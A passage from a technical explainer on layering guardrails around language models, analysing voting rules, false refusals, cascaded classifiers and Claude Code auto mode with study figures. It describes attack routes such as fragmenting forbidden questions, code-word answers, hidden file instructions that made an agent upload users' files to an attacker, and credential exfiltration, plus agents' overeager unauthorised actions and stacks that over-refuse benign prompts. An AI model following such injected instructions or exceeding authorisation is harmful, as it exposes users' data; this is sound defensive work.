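This shows that we can't attribute the shared failures to the safeguards themselves based on this experiment. It doesn't show that the safeguards are independent, because independent safeguards would have correlations near zero. Adjusting for how readily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation. Correlation from this source still matters to an operator, because in the earlier example of easy and hard attacks, all of the correlation came from differences in difficulty and the stack lost just as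 much protection.

When all seven safeguards received the same 800 attack prompts, four returned the model's own answer to nearly every prompt. Two never intervened, so their correlation was exactly 1. Without the unprotected model for comparison, these two would look like working detectors that miss the same attacks.

The guard model cut attack success from 0.74 to 0.03, while the best of the other six layers cut it only to 0.65. The guard model's correlations with the other layers were close to zero, but mainly because it missed so few attacks that there was little to compare.

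A second kind of attack, which tried about one thirtieth as many prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time. It succeeded only 22% of the time against the unprotected model, so most of the guard's apparent advantage had disappeared. The comparison is inexact because the two searches ran separately and produced different prompts. Still, an operator who had tested only the first attack would have badly overestimated how much protection the guard provided.

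The researchers then attacked the whole stack. Based on the individual results, 47% of attempts should have got past the six safeguards other than the guard model, but 57% did. The strongest of the six had let through 65% by itself, so the other five helped, though less than expected. With the guard model included, 2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

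### False refusals in the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed counted a false refusal whenever a benign prompt got no answer, whether a filter blocked the prompt or the model declined it.

| | 100 matched benign prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model without safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Seven safeguards, combined from individual tests | 60% | 90% |
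| Seven safeguards, if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| Seven safeguards, assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

The combined figure counts a prompt as refused if at least one safeguard refused it when tested alone. It is 60% on the matched prompts, well below the 81% expected if the safeguards refused independently, because they tended to refuse the same prompts. This overlap should have made the stack cheaper to run, by the reasoning for a two-layer veto.

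The assembled stack refused 83% of the matched prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to safeguards that change the input to later ones. The added system prompt changes the context in which the model answers, and the voting safeguard replaces the original prompt with altered copies. Together, they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The researchers add that the probes then read internal activations already affected by these changes.

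If all seven safeguards had only inspected the original prompt, the stack would have refused about 60%. The two-layer formula can't predict the extra refusals because it only covers votes on an unchanged prompt.

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model raised false refusals on the matched prompts from 26% to 83%, with no measurable gain against the main attack. Both collections of benign prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates for ordinary users would probably be much lower. The gap between the predicted and measured rates is more useful to an operator than the rates themselves.

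Some of the false blocks occurred because the cut-offs didn't carry over to other sets of prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the cut-offs for four safeguards to block 1% of a separate collection of 805 general instructions. At that setting, one of the two probes blocked 26% of the matched benign prompts and 15% of the OR-Bench prompts, while the other blocked 7% and 1%.

The repeat on Llama-2 confirmed only some of these findings. The attack succeeded against the unprotected model 15% of the time. The baseline correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, so it was no use for comparing safeguards. The six safeguards without the guard model again let through more attacks than predicted, 6.3% instead of 1.3%. The full stack refused every benign prompt, but Llama-2 alone refused half of the matched prompts and 88% of the others.

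The study covers single-message jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and neither model is current. The operator of an email agent should not rely on the study's rates, but can use the same methods.

### A table of joint errors

The simplest check is to run two layers on the same attacks and count how often each catches attacks the other misses. Suppose the operator of the email agent runs the classifier and the judge on the 200 attacks kept back for testing and gets these invented results.

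| | Judge votes block | Judge misses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier votes block | 118 | 12 | 130 |
| Classifier misses | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The classifier misses 35% of attacks and the judge misses 20%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 7%, or 14 attacks. They both miss 28, so a veto would catch 86% of attacks rather than 93%. The correlation is 0.37, a little over half the maximum of 0.68 possible with these miss rates. A second table, made from legitimate requests, gives the overlap in false alarms.

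Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, used tables of this form to compare ten measures of how much classifiers differ. The disagreement measure is the share of cases that exactly one classifier gets right, here (12 + 42) / 200, or 27%. The double-fault measure is the share that both get wrong, here 14%. Yule's *Q*, which they recommend for its simplicity, is here (118 × 28 − 12 × 42) / (118 × 28 + 12 × 42), or 0.74. It equals 0 for independent classifiers.

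The diversity measures were poor guides to building a better system. In Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments on real data, greater diversity had only a weak relationship with how much a combination of classifiers improved on its best member. They also describe two groups of three classifiers that get the highest possible score on one of the diversity measures. In the first group, two classifiers are always right and one is always wrong, so a majority vote is always right. In the second, one is always right and two are always wrong, so the majority is always wrong.

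The operator can skip the diversity score and count joint errors directly. With two layers and a veto, the double-fault rate on attacks is the share of attacks that get through. With more layers, the operator should count the attacks that all of them miss, because the tables for each pair of layers don't determine that number. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a separate table for each type of attack, which will show whether the layers are complementary.

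The operator also has to decide beforehand how to count a vote that sends a request to a person. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those actions counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. Changing how such votes were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions.

### Removing one layer at a time

Another check is to remove each layer in turn and count the additional attacks the stack misses and the legitimate requests it no longer blocks. In the example, under a veto rule, removing the classifier lets 12 more attacks through, and removing the judge lets 42 more through. If the layers only inspect requests and all of them vote, the operator can calculate these numbers from logged votes without running the stack again.

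A layer's own score doesn't show whether it catches what the other layers miss. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extra rules caught none of the dangerous actions that any group of three judges had missed. Adding the original rule layer to the same groups caught far more additional dangerous actions than adding a fourth judge did, at least when actions sent to a person counted as missed.

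Testing the system with one layer removed at a time can also mislead when two layers are near-duplicates. Each appears useless because the other catches the same attacks, but removing both could let many of those attacks through. The operator should remove one and repeat the whole test before removing another.

In a cascade, the effect of removing a layer depends on what happens to the requests it would have checked. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, showed this with BARBICAN, their gateway for tool calls. A classifier late in the gateway receives only borderline cases, which were 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts in their test. Switching the classifier off changed 674 decisions if its cases failed open, 135 if they stayed unresolved and the gateway's other rules handled them, and 12 under the gateway's own fallback.

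To separate the effect of the classifier's verdicts from these side effects, they left the classifier in place but fixed its answer. Always answering "malicious" improved 12 decisions, while always answering "benign" worsened 140. The verdicts could therefore affect at most 152 decisions, all on attack prompts, so even a perfect classifier in that position could do no better than one that always answered "malicious". Replacing the classifier with a much stronger model made almost no difference.

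Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend combining removal with a test in which the operator runs the stack once with the layer's vote fixed at allow and once with it fixed at block. The layer can influence only the decisions that differ between the two runs. If few decisions differ, a better model won't help much, and the operator should look at which requests reach the layer and what the stack does with its vote.

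### Testing the assembled stack

The last check is to run the complete stack, with its live settings and order, on the same attacks and legitimate requests. The operator can then compare each actual decision with the one calculated from the layers' individual votes. A mismatch could mean that one layer changed the text before another received it, that a layer timed out, or that an earlier layer approved a request that a later one would have blocked.

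The test should include a run with no guardrails, because some attacks would fail anyway. On Llama-2, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%) but hardly changed how many succeeded, since the model would have refused most of those prompts itself. The block rate is therefore a very poor measure of the protection the probe added.

A fixed set of attacks also can't show how the stack performs against someone who adapts to it. The operator should use more than one kind of attack and, where possible, let the testers revise their attempts after seeing what the stack blocks. The log should record the exact version of every model, because a vendor's update can change which mistakes two layers share even if the operator has changed nothing. In Yang's study, a different version than expected answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to one judge.

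## What tests of combined guardrails have found

In early 2025, two companies that sell AI security products compared individual guardrails. Tests from 2026 compared several rules for combining the same guardrails, and Anthropic measured a staged system on live traffic.

### Single products in 2025

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. Its testers set every filter to its strictest level and used the same language model on all three platforms. They finished before 10 March 2025. The input filters gave these results.

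| | Jailbreaks blocked (of 123) | Benign prompts blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Platform 1 | 65 | 1 |
| Platform 2 | 112 | 6 |
| Platform 3 | 114 | 131 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more benign prompts. Of its 131 false positives, 95 were mathematics questions. At these rates, in 100,000 requests containing 100 attacks, Platform 3 would stop 93 attacks and block about 13,100 legitimate requests, while Platform 2 would stop 91 attacks and block about 600 legitimate requests. All three platforms were on their strictest setting, yet their false-positive rates ranged from 0.1% to 13.1%. The number of jailbreaks Platform 1 blocked is approximate, because Unit 42 also reports that it missed 51, which leaves seven unaccounted for.

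The testers then switched the input filters off to see what the output filters would catch. The model's own training led it to refuse 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, and the output filters stopped another 8 to 13.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of products in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. They work at Enkrypt AI, whose own guardrails were among those tested. They argue that no guardrail can simultaneously minimise missed attacks, damage to useful answers, and the burden of false alarms and delays. Microsoft's Azure filter, for example, had a perfect F1 score on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but 0.01 on one collection of attacks. Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 0.92 on those attacks and 0.11 on a public collection of everyday prompts.

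Moving one guardrail's cut-off reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other, but replacing a weak guardrail can reduce both. GPT-4o, used as a judge, outscored Guardrails AI's filter on nine of the ten collections, although it took nearly three times as long. Neither company compared rules for combining votes.

### The Sentinel Agents test

Gosmar and Dahl did compare them, in the November 2026 version of their study. They applied several combining rules to the same stored outputs.

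The language model Grok 4.7 wrote the 1,000 test messages. The 500 attacks cover prompt injection (200), data theft (100), false or unsupported statements (100), tool misuse (50) and impersonation (50). The 500 benign messages are deliberately difficult and include quotations of attacks, authorised data exports and discussions of security flaws.

Three layers checked each message. The first applied four pattern rules, and the second was a behaviour check for bursts of messages, repeated probing and abnormal length. The third was a local model, either Gemma 4 12B or Qwen3 8B, which scored five kinds of risk from 0 to 1. It flagged a message if the score for prompt injection was at least 0.70 or any other score was at least 0.50.

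| Rule | Gemma 4: attacks flagged | Gemma 4: benign flagged | Qwen3: attacks flagged | Qwen3: benign flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
| Any layer (OR) | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| Pattern rules and model must agree | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Majority of the three layers | 158 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Cascade | 419 | 57 | 232 | 23 |

The pattern rules caught 130 attacks, and Gemma caught all of them too. The rules also flagged 50 benign messages, 27 of which Gemma had passed. Under OR, the rules therefore added 27 false positives and no detections.

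Majority voting failed because two of the layers were weak. The pattern rules caught 130 of the 180 attacks that Gosmar and Dahl had labelled easy and none of the other 320. The behaviour check caught 28 attacks, all of which the pattern rules had missed. A majority therefore required Gemma and one of these two layers to agree, which limited it to at most 158 attacks. The two weaker layers outvoted Gemma on the other 261 attacks it detected.

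Qwen3 gave the opposite result under OR because it had missed many attacks that the other layers could detect. At the preset cut-offs it missed 150 of the 200 prompt injections and 41 of the 50 impersonation attacks. The counts in the table show that 31 of the 59 extra detections came from the pattern rules and 28 from the behaviour check. All 47 extra false positives came from the pattern rules. Adding only the behaviour check to Qwen3 would have raised detections from 217 to 245 without flagging another benign message.

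That result is weaker than it looks because the 1,000 messages came from 946 conversations, so a check that looks for patterns across several messages had almost nothing to inspect. Gosmar and Dahl also ran the check on 100 longer conversations, half of them hostile. It caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones but flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones, including every conversation in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. Combined with the pattern rules under OR, it caught all 50 hostile conversations and still flagged the same 25 harmless ones. Gosmar and Dahl recommend giving the check's output to the judging model as evidence and not treating it as a verdict.

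In the cascade, two of the four pattern rules could flag a message by themselves, and the model decided all other messages. Gosmar and Dahl chose these two rules by their wording, before counting any results. The two rules flagged 89 of the 1,000 messages without calling the model, which took more than nine seconds per message.

The saving would be much smaller on live traffic. Comparing the Qwen3 counts shows that between 12 and 15 of the 89 messages were benign. Gemma would have flagged those messages too, so its total didn't change. But if nearly all traffic is legitimate, nearly all the messages these rules settle will be false alarms. Ordinary traffic should trigger the rules less often than this test did, because the test's benign half contained many phrases that the rules search for.

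### Recalibration did more than the combining rule

Gosmar and Dahl then checked whether Qwen3 had failed to recognise the attacks or had only given them low scores. They split the conversations into two halves. On the first half, they multiplied all of a model's cut-offs by a single factor, chosen to give the highest F1 score, and they tested that factor on the second half. For Qwen3 the factor was 0.60, which lowered the cut-off for prompt injection from 0.70 to 0.42 and the others from 0.50 to 0.30.

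| Second half of the data | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3, preset cut-offs | 39.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3, recalibrated | 68.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4, preset cut-offs | 85.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 4, recalibrated | 89.5% | 13.9% |

Most of Qwen3's misses came from its scoring scale. Recalibration raised its detection rate by 29 percentage points and its false-positive rate by 2.5. Adding the other two layers under OR raised detection by only 12 points and false positives by 9. The comparison is slightly uneven because the OR figures cover all 1,000 messages, but the gap is large. An operator whose judge misses many attacks should check its cut-offs before adding layers.

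The new cut-offs suit a test set in which half of the messages are attacks, because the F1 score depends on the share of attacks. If one message in a thousand were an attack, recalibration would lower Qwen3's precision from 2.4% to 1.7%. For live traffic, it is safer to choose cut-offs by setting a limit on false positives.

The study can't show how much pattern rules would add on real traffic. The difficulty levels depend largely on whether an attack contains wording that the rules search for, and the tool-misuse messages were written so that the rules wouldn't match them. Both choices lower the rules' detection rate, while the difficult benign messages raise their false-positive rate. A language model also wrote all the attacks, which may make them easier for another language model to recognise. The labels seem sound, since two people independently relabelled 100 messages and agreed with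 the original division into attacks and benign messages on 98 and 99 of them.

### Detectors for web agents

A web agent is an AI system that browses sites and acts on them for a user, so anyone who can post a comment or an image may be able to plant instructions for it. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five text detectors and five image detectors against such attacks. The text set has 991 attacks and 2,707 harmless passages, and the image set has 2,022 attacks and 948 harmless images, most of them screenshots.

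| | Attack texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Attack images flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.1% | 38.1% | 0.2% |
| Any detector | 30.8% | 1.7% | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Majority of five | 5.9% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

The best single detector in both the text and image sets was GPT-4o instructed to look for injected content, called PromptArmor in its text version. Flagging a passage whenever any text detector flagged it caught 31 more attacks than PromptArmor alone, but also flagged 43 more harmless passages. Liu and colleagues describe the increase in false positives as slight, but that is hard to accept for images, where the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 13.8%. In 100,000 images with 100 attacks, the any-detector rule would stop about 12 more attacks than GPT-4o alone and block about 13,600 more harmless images.

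Majority voting did so badly on text partly because two of the five detectors caught no attacks. Flagging an attack took three votes, so the other three detectors all had to catch it.

Liu and colleagues did not test a rule requiring two votes, but its results can also be calculated from the published rates. It would have caught 183 attacks, or 18.5%, with no false positives, because no two text detectors flagged the same harmless passage. PromptArmor alone caught 274 attacks and flagged three harmless passages, which would make it the better choice for most operators.

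A web page contains many passages, and one false alarm can make the agent abandon the page. The harmless comments in the test came from 120 pages with an average of 6.7 passages each. The any-detector rule wrongly flagged 2.5% of these comments. Liu and colleagues estimate that, if errors are independent, it would raise a false alarm on 15.5% of pages.

Combining detectors that inspect different inputs, such as text and screenshots, looks more promising. When attacks put a fake pop-up window on the page, all five text detectors together caught only 1.4% of them, but GPT-4o caught 75% from screenshots. The best text detectors did better than the image detectors at catching instructions hidden in web forms. Liu and colleagues did not report results for text and image detectors combined, so the false positive rate of that combination is unknown.

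Some attacks would get past any combination of these text detectors. Every detector missed web forms designed to obtain personal data without an explicit instruction. None had been trained on attacks against web agents. Training one of them on a single kind of attack raised its detection of that kind from zero to 90%, but it still caught none of the others. Rewording one set of attacks to remove the explicit instructions cut PromptArmor's detection rate by about half.

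### Anthropic's staged classifiers

Anthropic built a narrower system to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. Attackers split a forbidden question into fragments and scattered them through a harmless text, or they told the model to answer in code words. Each classifier then had only part of the evidence, and if both voted to allow, no rule for combining their votes could detect the attack.

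Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This required 50% more computation, so the researchers added a smaller classifier to decide which exchanges needed the full check. In the final version, a linear probe on the protected model's internal activations does this screening. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces those activations.

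If the probe's score passes a cut-off, a larger classifier also checks the exchange. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The researchers tested this system in a shadow deployment, which corresponds to log-only mode, on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

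At these rates, about 5,500 of every 100,000 queries would reach the larger classifier and 50 would be flagged. If the probe blocked queries itself at the same cut-off, it would block all 5,500. Because the probe only escalates them, Anthropic could set its cut-off low enough to catch most attacks without interrupting many users.

The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, and some of those queries may have been attacks. The false-positive rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, but precision cannot be calculated from this figure. A system that looks for a few rare subjects can also reach a low rate more easily than one that looks for prompt injection in every email.

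| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The large fall in cost is credible, but the gain in protection is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the testers' rewards between some rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found attacks on the two-stage cascade that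 worked for all the questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which would be a fall of 87%. The older figure comes from about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The fall is only about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table. The cascade without a probe refused even fewer queries, so the probe's clearest benefit is that it takes little compute.

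The researchers also tested pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests. A probe paired with a separate classifier let through fewer attacks than two separate classifiers did, and the scores within that pair were less correlated. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the test data, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and its partner. Adding more classifiers of the same kind brings diminishing returns. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) describes an ensemble of nine copies of one small classifier, each trained on a different dataset, in which five copies gave most of the achievable improvement.

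### How far the results can be compared

The tests differ in three ways that affect their numbers.

| Test | Share of attacks | Legitimate requests | Cut-offs |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 11% | everyday, mathematics and coding prompts | strictest setting available |
| Gosmar and Dahl | 50% | written to resemble attacks | fixed in advance, then recalibrated on separate data |
| Liu and colleagues, text | 27% | ordinary comments, emails and web text | not tuned on web-agent attacks |
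| Liu and colleagues, images | 68% | ordinary images and screenshots | not tuned on web-agent attacks |
| Cunningham and colleagues, live run | unknown | whatever users sent | earlier versions set to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chats |

Precision and F1 scores depend on the share of attacks in a test, so only detection and false-positive rates can be compared between tests, and only with caution. Gemma had a false-positive rate of 11.4% and PromptArmor had one of 0.1%, but Gemma's benign messages included quoted attacks, while PromptArmor's were mostly ordinary web content, so these rates don't show how the two would compare on the same messages.

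A combination can look much better than it is when it is tested on the data used to set its cut-offs. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of 10% for an average of three small models on the data used to calibrate it. On a separate set of 200 prompts, the F1 score fell to 0.71. *Gate AI* (2026), which appears to be a test by the system's own developers, describes a sounder procedure. It uses a single cut-off for all benchmarks, set using predictions on held-out data and a fixed limit on false positives. The paper also reports that the language models inside the detector may have seen the benchmarks during training.

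*An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) gives no usable figures for combining votes. Dewangan and Msahli built a stack that includes a rule filter, a classifier and a majority vote of several judges. They report an AUROC of 0.94 for the classifier, which measures how well it ranks attacks above legitimate requests, and an F1 score of 0.91 for the judges. Those measures can't be compared, and there is no result for a single judge. The paper also puts the success rate of the same attacks on unguarded models at 0.6% in one place and above 40% for some models in another.

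In both the Sentinel Agents test and *WAInjectBench*, which used different legitimate messages, majority voting caught fewer than half as many attacks as the best single layer. Letting any layer block always added false positives, but the gain in detection varied from nothing with Gemma to about 12 percentage points with Qwen3 and with the image detectors. If only one request in a thousand were an attack, the added false positives would far outnumber the added detections in every case. Neither test included a group of layers of similar quality, so they provide little evidence about majority voting among such layers. Their layers also returned only flag or pass, so the results don't show whether counting warn votes, as balanced mode does, is worthwhile. Anthropic's probe comes closest to casting a warn vote, but its warning triggers a second check and never counts towards a block without that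 check.

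## Choosing a mode for the action at stake

The four-layer example has enough information to calculate the trade-off in each step towards a stricter mode. The counts again cover 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks.

| Change of mode | Extra attacks stopped | Extra legitimate requests blocked | Extra false blocks per extra attack stopped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Permissive to veto alone | 25.0 | 3,877 | 155 |
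| Veto alone to balanced | 3.3 | 890 | 271 |
| Balanced to strict | 2.2 | 13,704 | 6,345 |

Moving from balanced to strict mode catches two more attacks but adds 6,345 false blocks for each, far more than strict mode's overall average of 187 per attack caught.

Let *M* be the cost of a missed attack and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate request. If a stricter mode stops Δ*A* more attacks and blocks Δ*F* more legitimate requests, the change is worthwhile when Δ*A* × *M* is greater than Δ*F* × *B*, or

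*M* / *B* > Δ*F* / Δ*A*.

An operator should therefore tighten the mode only if one missed attack is worse than the number of false blocks in the last column. An operator who considers a missed attack 1,000 times as bad as a false block should choose balanced mode, because 1,000 is above the figure for balanced mode (271) but below the figure for strict mode (6,345).

Converting the ratio into time can help. If a false block wastes two minutes of a user's time, the veto is worth using when a missed attack would do more than about five hours' worth of damage. The threshold is nine hours for balanced mode and 211 hours for strict mode. A leaked contract could easily create more than nine hours of work for a company, but a message moved to the wrong folder would create less than five.

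These figures depend on the base rate of attacks, which an operator can estimate from live traffic. If one request in 100 were an attack, they would fall to about 15, 27 and 629. If one in 10,000 were an attack, they would be ten times higher than in the table.

The operator can get most of the protection with fewer false blocks. The in-between rule from the four-layer example, which needs one block vote and a second flag, stops 19.6 more attacks than permissive mode and adds only 23 false blocks for each. Also blocking on two or more warnings adds 271 false blocks for each further attack stopped. The veto also blocks requests with one block vote and three allows, which adds 634 false blocks for each further attack stopped. With these four layers, which all test for the same hazard, the veto alone is therefore never the best choice if the operator can write a rule that requires a second flag.

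### Long tasks and repeated attempts

An agent may make dozens of tool calls in one task, and an attacker may try more than once. If the stack judges each call independently, the chance of at least one false block in 50 legitimate calls is 1 − (1 − *F*)⁵⁰. The chance that at least one of ten attacks gets through is 1 − *D*¹⁰.

| Mode | Legitimate 50-call tasks interrupted | Attackers who succeed at least once in ten tries |
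|---|---:|---:|
| Permissive | 3% | 98% |
| Veto alone | 87% | 48% |
| Balanced | 92% | 26% |
| Strict | over 99.9% | 8% |

If a block ends the task, a false block loses all the user's work so far. Only permissive mode lets most long tasks run uninterrupted, but it offers almost no protection against a persistent attacker. Changing modes therefore doesn't solve the problem for an operator with a long-running agent, who can instead have the stack judge fewer calls, reduce the work lost to each block, or improve the layers.

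The figures in the first column would be lower if false alarms clustered on certain kinds of task. For example, if all of balanced mode's false alarms fell on the 10% of tasks that involve security work, the stack would interrupt about 10% of all tasks instead of 92%, but almost no security task would finish.

An attacker's tries also tend to succeed or fail together. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into running a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. If a prompt that works once nearly always works, a prompt that fails once will probably fail again, so repeating it gains the attacker little. In the extreme case, where ten identical tries all succeed or all fail, the attacker's chance of getting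 past balanced mode would be 3%, the same as with one try.

Dependence between tries alone can raise the 26% to at most 30%, ten times the chance for a single try. But an attacker who learns from each block can exceed 30%, because later tries are more likely to succeed than the first.

### Anthropic's figures for injection and auto mode

Anthropic reports that on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts by an adaptive attacker. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate would give a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The reported 5–6% could be lower because successes cluster on a few weak scenarios. The 0.1% may also be rounded, since a true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%.

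Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has an auto mode that replaces most requests for the user's approval with a classifier. According to the same post, the classifier catches about 83% of "overeager" actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, with no attacker involved, so the 83% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier detects prompt injection.

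Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the tests behind these numbers. The classifier has a fast first stage that is biased towards blocking, and a slower second stage that rechecks only what the first flagged.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
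| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

The choice between one stage and two also depends on how many false blocks are acceptable for each extra catch. If one call in a thousand were overeager, using the first stage alone would catch about ten more overeager calls per 100,000 calls and block about 8,100 more harmless ones. The second stage is worth having unless missing one overeager action is worse than blocking about 780 harmless ones.

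At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 18% of 50-call tasks would include at least one false positive if errors were independent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer team's sessions included at least one denial, whether correct or not.

False blocks are tolerable in auto mode because a block doesn't end the task. The agent receives the reason for the denial and looks for a safer route, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. If a retry takes five seconds, switching from permissive mode to the veto in the worked example is worthwhile when a missed attack does damage equivalent to more than 13 minutes of lost time. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and involve the user, or end the session if nobody is present. This cutoff also limits repeated attacks. An attacker with three tries against balanced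 mode would get through about 9% of the time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three recent Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this would put the true success rate below 0.4% at 95% confidence. But repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, and zero successes in 72 scenarios only puts the share of vulnerable scenarios below about 4%. Attacks on the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test could show little of what the classifier added.

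The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older model. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger later got an attack through auto mode in three of five runs, and a variant in three or four of five. Those samples are far too small to estimate a general success rate, but they show that it is above zero.

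### A mode for each kind of action

A stack can use different modes for different requests. Suppose five of an agent's 50 calls could do lasting harm. If the stack checks those five in balanced mode and the other 45 in permissive mode, it will interrupt 24% of legitimate tasks, compared with 92% if it used balanced mode for all 50. It will still catch 97% of attacks on those five calls.

Auto mode similarly sorts calls by how easily someone could undo them. Tools that only read or search run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review them through version control, which records every change. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder. Whether a command is reversible can depend on the situation, so the classifier also receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard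 unsaved changes.

The mode can also depend on how sensitive the data is. Auto mode distinguishes secrets from other confidential information and checks whether a code repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends anything there. It also has hard denials for sending code or secrets to outside parties. The user can't override these by asking and has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

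A list of approved destinations can fail to prevent data theft. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data to only a few addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, which the agent used to upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there.

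Reducing *M* can also make a looser mode safe. Running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no credentials or internet access limits the damage a missed attack can do. A sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. Isolation would also have stopped the credential theft in the phishing exercise, where the user had apparently asked for the action and no classifier had anything unusual to detect.

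For the email agent, an operator might start with these settings.

| Action | If an attack gets through | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Search or summarize the inbox | little direct harm, but injected text can influence later actions | permissive |
| Save a draft or file a message | the user can undo it | permissive |
| Send a message to a colleague | embarrassing, rarely serious | block when any two layers flag it |
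| Send an attachment outside the company | nobody can take it back | balanced, but ask the user instead of blocking |
| Send a message containing a password | nobody can take it back, and it may expose other systems | block on the scanner's vote alone |

A table that assigns a mode to each type of call can miss harm spread over several calls, just as the tool-call policy check can, so the mode should depend on the data as well as the type of call.

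### Asking a person

If the stack asks the user about a flagged action instead of blocking it, a false alarm takes only a few seconds to resolve, provided the user is there to answer. Detection then also depends on the user. If the stack flags a share *D* of attacks and the user rejects a share *h* of those, the combined detection rate is *D* × *h*. In balanced mode, a user who rejects nine in ten flagged attacks would lower the rate from 97% to 87%.

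Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after answering many of them. Anthropic first found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of them, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue. In the worked example, 98% of the requests that balanced mode flags are legitimate, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

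An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor working for Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

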